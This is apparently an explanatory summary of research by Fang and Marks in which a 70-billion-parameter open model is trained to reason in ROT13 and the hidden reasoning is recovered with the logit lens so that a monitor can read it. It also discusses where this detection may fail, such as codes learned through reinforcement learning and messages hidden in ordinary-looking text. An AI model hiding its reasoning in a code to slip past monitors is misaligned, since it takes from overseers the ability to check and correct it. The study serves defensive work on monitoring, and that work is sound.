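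The researchers therefore trained an open model with 70 billion parameters on about 85,500 examples whose reasoning they had converted to ROT13. It learned to reason in the cipher and answer in English. On 50 questions that took several steps, such as naming the capital of the state where a certain president was born, it got 72% right. Open models had seemed unable to do this when they were only prompted, but training gave this one the ability.

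The researchers read the reasoning with a method called the logit lens. A model's last step converts its final internal state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state at an earlier layer, which shows the word that state most resembles. While the model was spelling out the ROT13 version of "Albany", the logit lens often showed "Albany" itself in the later middle layers. The method worked best at around layer 58 of 80.

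The raw result is a string of fragments, such as "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". A small language model turned these fragments into readable paragraphs, and a larger one compared the paragraphs with the true reasoning. Keeping only the words the method identified with high confidence made the reconstruction significantly better. Neither model needed the cipher or had to decode any letters, so a monitor's poor spelling would not matter here.

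The result may not carry over to codes that a model develops by itself. Fang and Marks trained their model on direct translations of its own earlier reasoning, which may have encouraged it to keep thinking in English and convert the words only at the end. They expect that a code learned through reinforcement learning could be more complex and further from English. Their cipher was also easy to notice, and a simple program could reverse it. If a message were hidden in ordinary-looking text, the internal states at the word "large" would probably point to "large", whether or not the word also meant "go".
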